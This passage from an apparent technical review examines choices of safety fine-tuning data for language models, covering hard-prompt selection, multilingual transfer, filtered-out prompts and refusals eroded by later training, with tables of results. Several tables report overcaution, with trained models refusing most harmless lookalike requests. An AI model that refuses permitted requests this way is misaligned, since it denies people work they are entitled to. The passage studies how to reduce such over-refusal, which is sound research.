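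Requests that nearly always get harmful replies can also be poor training material. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If all the replies are harmful, or all are safe, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) leaves out such prompts for this reason. If a prompt gets a harmful reply 99% of the time, a group of eight replies will be entirely harmful 92% of the time. If it gets one half the time, the eight replies will be all harmful or all safe less than 1% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem if the refusals come from a source other than the model being trained.

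### The hardest prompts against random ones

If a high failure rate is a good guide to where data is needed, training on the prompts a model fails most often should work better than training on random prompts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested this on two small Llama models. They collected 64 replies from each model to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and had three judge models vote on every reply. For the 8B model, they kept the 2,388 prompts that got a harmful reply at least once but not every time.

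One version of the model was trained on the half of these prompts with the highest failure rates, and another on a random half. In both cases, the target replies were safe ones the model itself had written. Two more versions were also trained on an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The table shows failure rates on new jailbreaks and over-refusal rates on new harmless lookalikes.

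| Training data | 8B, failure | 8B, over-refusal | 3B, failure | 3B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Without the harmless prompts, training on the hardest half instead of a random half made little difference, because both versions refused almost anything that looked like a jailbreak. When the harmless prompts were included, the hardest half gave failure rates 2.8 and 3.4 points lower than the random half, but over-refusal was 19.0 and 13.8 points higher.

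Much of the gain therefore comes from refusing more readily. A developer could reach the same 5.1% failure rate on the 8B model without selecting hard prompts. They would send 58% of requests to the version trained on the random half alone and the rest to the version also trained on harmless prompts. This combination would refuse about 58% of the harmless lookalikes, compared with 49.0% for the version trained on the hardest half. The same calculation for the 3B model gives 75%, compared with 66.2%. Choosing hard prompts seems to help, but less than the failure rates alone suggest. The experiment may understate the difference between hard and easy prompts, since a random half contains many of the hard ones.

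Gupta and colleagues measured each prompt's failure rate instead of predicting it. A risk model's predictions would be less accurate, so selecting prompts by predicted failure would probably help less. But it would take much less work, because measuring took 320,000 judged replies for each model. A developer could use a risk model to decide which prompts are worth measuring.

Other methods of choosing examples have also beaten random choice by modest amounts. Kang and colleagues chose jailbreaks that were as far apart as possible in Mistral 7B's activations. After training on 100 of these, the model refused 498 of about 2,000 new jailbreaks, compared with 461 after training on 100 random ones. Their method beat random choice at all six training sizes on both test sets, but on one test set, training on 80 chosen examples led to the same number of refusals as training on 90 random ones.

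The advantage over random selection also shrinks as the number of safety examples grows. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) added safety examples to ordinary fine-tuning, selecting them for varied subjects and clear refusals. With 150 examples, the failure rate was 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for random examples. With 500, the rates were 7.8% and 8.7%. *Pharmacist* (2025) trained a separate model to select the data and reports harmfulness scores 3.54% lower on average than with random selection.

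*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 examples chosen using a refusal signal inside the model worked about as well as the full set of 40,000. The study compared this method with two other filters and the full set, so it doesn't show how well 700 randomly chosen examples would have worked.

*DataRx* (2026) describes a method close to selection by predicted failure. It measures the refusal signal in a reference refusal, subtracts the signal in the model's own reply to the same prompt, and favours the prompts with the largest difference. Because the score depends on the model's own replies, developers have to recompute it for each new model. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a method that favours variety instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features, then favours prompts that add the most new features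 for their length. When prompts were selected without the adjustment for length, the trained model did better on jailbreaks but worse on simple harmful questions.

### Does English data protect other languages?

The example with groups A and B assumed that new data helps only the group it belongs to. But safety training in one language often helps in others, so a developer has to add up the benefits across all languages.

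Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani measured this in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) using RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started from Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed, then trained them to prefer the refusals. The table shows average failure rates for six higher-resource languages, including English, and six lower-resource ones: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

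| Training data | Examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

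English examples alone prevented most failures in every language group. In the 70B model, adding the other eleven languages cut the lower-resource failure rate from 9.1% to 0.8%, but this took twelve times as much data. The English data lowered that rate by about 21 percentage points per 1,000 examples, compared with about a quarter of a point for the other languages. In the 8B model, the failure rate in the lower-resource languages was higher after training on all twelve languages than after training on English alone.

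The researchers also trained the 8B model on one language at a time, using equal amounts of data for a fairer comparison. English data worked better than Latvian data even on Latvian requests, where the model failed 6.2% of the time after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. English data also worked better than same-language data for Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian requests, though not for Czech or Slovenian. After training on Latvian data, the model failed on 35% of English requests. A developer who responded to a high failure rate in Latvian by adding Latvian examples would have done worse than one who added English examples.

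English data may not always be enough, because the training and test requests came from the same generator and covered the same kinds of harm, which probably made transfer easier. The 8B model trained only on English also became much less likely to reply in the user's language when that language was German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian.

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tested two models whose original safety training was intact and found that English safety training transferred less well to other languages in one of them. After safety training on English alone, Gemma-2-9B failed on 1.16% of requests in AdvBench-x and 3.87% in MultiJail, both multilingual tests. Qwen3-8B failed on 5.88% and 23.39%. With translated examples added, Gemma's rates fell to 0.19% and 2.29%, and Qwen's to 1.82% and 8.29%, though the translations presumably also made the training set larger.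 The paper gives two very different MultiJail rates for Qwen before training, 15.17% and 28.11%, so it is unclear whether English-only training helped Qwen on that test.

Miao and colleagues suggest that transfer depends on what they call shared safety pathways, chains of neurons in successive layers that support refusal in both English and another language. Disrupting these pathways in Qwen raised its failure rate on AdvBench-x from 32.5% to 91.7% in languages other than English, while disrupting random pathways of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers approximate the effect of one training step as:

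change in loss for language L ≈ −η (g_L · g_E + α g_L · g_L)

Loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired safe replies. The gradients g_E and g_L show how the loss for English and for language L changes with the shared parameters, η is the step size, and α is the weight given to examples in L. If g_E is (2, 1) and g_L is (1, −2), their dot product is zero, so English examples don't help with L, but examples in L still contribute 5α. English data therefore helps to the extent that the two languages require similar changes to the model. To a first approximation, a language's own data always helps.

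Training on data in several languages can make a model safer in a language missing from the training set. Gemma's failure rate on MultiJail in a given language fell even when that language was left out of training, from an average of 10.1% to 3.9% across five languages. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. It therefore makes sense to train on English and a varied set of other languages first, measure again, and write more examples in the languages where the model still fails.

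### Prompts that drop out of the training data

Prompts added to cover a weak spot may not become training examples. Developers often generate refusals for training by instructing the model itself to refuse, check the replies with another model, and discard prompts that didn't produce a refusal. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues found that this filtering removed 8,009 of 40,293 harmful political prompts, or 19.9%. The discarded prompts may be the ones that most need training data, since the model answered them even when told to refuse.

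Such losses can undo a plan based on a risk model. Suppose the process discards 10% of English prompts and 60% of Khmer ones. A developer who supplies 1,000 of each gets 900 English examples and 400 Khmer ones, and those 400 are the prompts the model already found easiest to refuse. Developers should therefore count the discarded prompts in each group. López-Ávila and colleagues retried with stronger instructions, which left only 79 political prompts, or 0.2%, without a refusal. They also tried attaching generic refusals from other prompts, but don't say which repair produces the better model.

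Filling the gaps with refusals alone made Qwen3-8B refuse many harmless requests. The aim was for the model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. After training on the repaired data, it refused 84.8% of the manipulative requests, up from 9.5%, and its rate of unsafe replies on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2.0%.

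To correct this, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic, one a harmless request for information and the other a request for propaganda or manipulation. In a separate comparison, they added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to a training set of refusals. On new pairs, refusal of the harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusal of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. For every 1,000 requests of each kind, this prevents about 288 mistaken refusals and causes about 42 more failures to refuse harmful requests. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the change is worth making unless such a failure is more than about seven times as bad as a mistaken refusal. A similar change to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reduced over-refusal from 82.0% to 28.7% and refusal of harmful requests from 85.3% to 81.0%.

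Xue and colleagues likewise found that harmless examples close to the harmful ones reduce over-refusal more than general instructions do. A developer who adds harmful prompts to address a weakness should therefore add similar harmless prompts too. Very large safety-training sets can also hurt general performance. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports losses with 10,000 or more examples, though the threshold varied between models.

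### Later training can erase refusals

More safety-training data may fix a weak spot only temporarily. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that models learn refusals as a narrow, nearly constant output that later training easily overwrites. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with the same phrase. In a training experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal within about 100 steps, roughly as fast as it learned an unrelated fixed sentence. The model may therefore learn the wording of a refusal without learning much about why the request is harmful.

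The researchers trained three base models on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless examples, then on another 10,000 harmless ones. In one version the safe replies were fixed refusals, and in the other each safe reply explained what was wrong with the specific request. The table shows failure rates on a separate set of harmful requests.

| Model | Fixed refusals, before later training | Fixed refusals, after | Specific replies, before later training | Specific replies, after |
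|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on specific replies were safer before and after the later training, but they didn't consistently lose less of their safety during it. In Llama, the failure rate rose by 26 points with specific replies and 38 with the other kind. In Mistral, it rose by about 60 points with either kind, and in Qwen it rose slightly more with specific replies. Most of the advantage in Qwen and Mistral existed before the later training began. All the models tested also had far less safety training than a commercial model, so their refusals may be unusually fragile.

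The content of the training replies also affects over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared training on refusal statements, explanations of why a request is unsafe, and both together. Explanations alone led to the fewest false refusals at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. For some weak spots, rewriting existing replies may therefore help more than collecting new prompts.

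When deciding where to add data, a developer should count only the improvement that remains in the finished model. If group B's failure rate falls from 20% to 5% and later training raises it to 15%, the 1,000 examples prevent 500 failures per 100,000 harmful requests instead of 1,500. Developers can mix safety examples into later training and remeasure each group after every stage. The average failure rate across all groups isn't enough, because a rare group could lose most of its protection without changing the average much.

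### When another remedy works better

More data is a natural remedy when a model doesn't detect the harm in a group of requests. When it detects the harm but answers anyway, adjusting its existing signals may need less data. Aziz and colleagues' repair for low-resource languages used only a few dozen examples per language, though many failures remained.

A developer can also change what the model learns from the same examples. Wang, Qin and colleagues trained models to reason under written safety guidelines, which greatly reduced failures on jailbreaks without adding harmful requests to the training data. To reduce false refusals, *Think Before Refusal* (2025) proposes a related method in which the model reflects on safety before refusing. Yuan and colleagues replaced refusal training with safe completions and improved results on dual-use requests while keeping the amount of safety training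 the same.

Which parameters are updated matters too. Miao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B had a failure rate of 24.5% on MultiJail after training that updated all its parameters, and 8.3% after training that updated only the safety pathways, 0.59% of the parameters. The difference was smaller in Gemma and Llama. If a weak spot persists after a developer adds examples, the training method may be the problem.

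Classifiers are useful for severe failures that training reduces only slowly. In group A, new data lowered the failure rate only from 50% to 45%. A classifier that stopped 80% of the failures would lower the rate from 50% to 10%, preventing 400 failures per 100,000 harmful requests, compared with 50 for the new data. But suppose there are 1,000 harmless requests on the same subject for every harmful one, and the classifier blocks 1% of them. It would block 25 harmless requests for every failure it prevents. That might be acceptable for requests about biological weapons but not for requests for insults.
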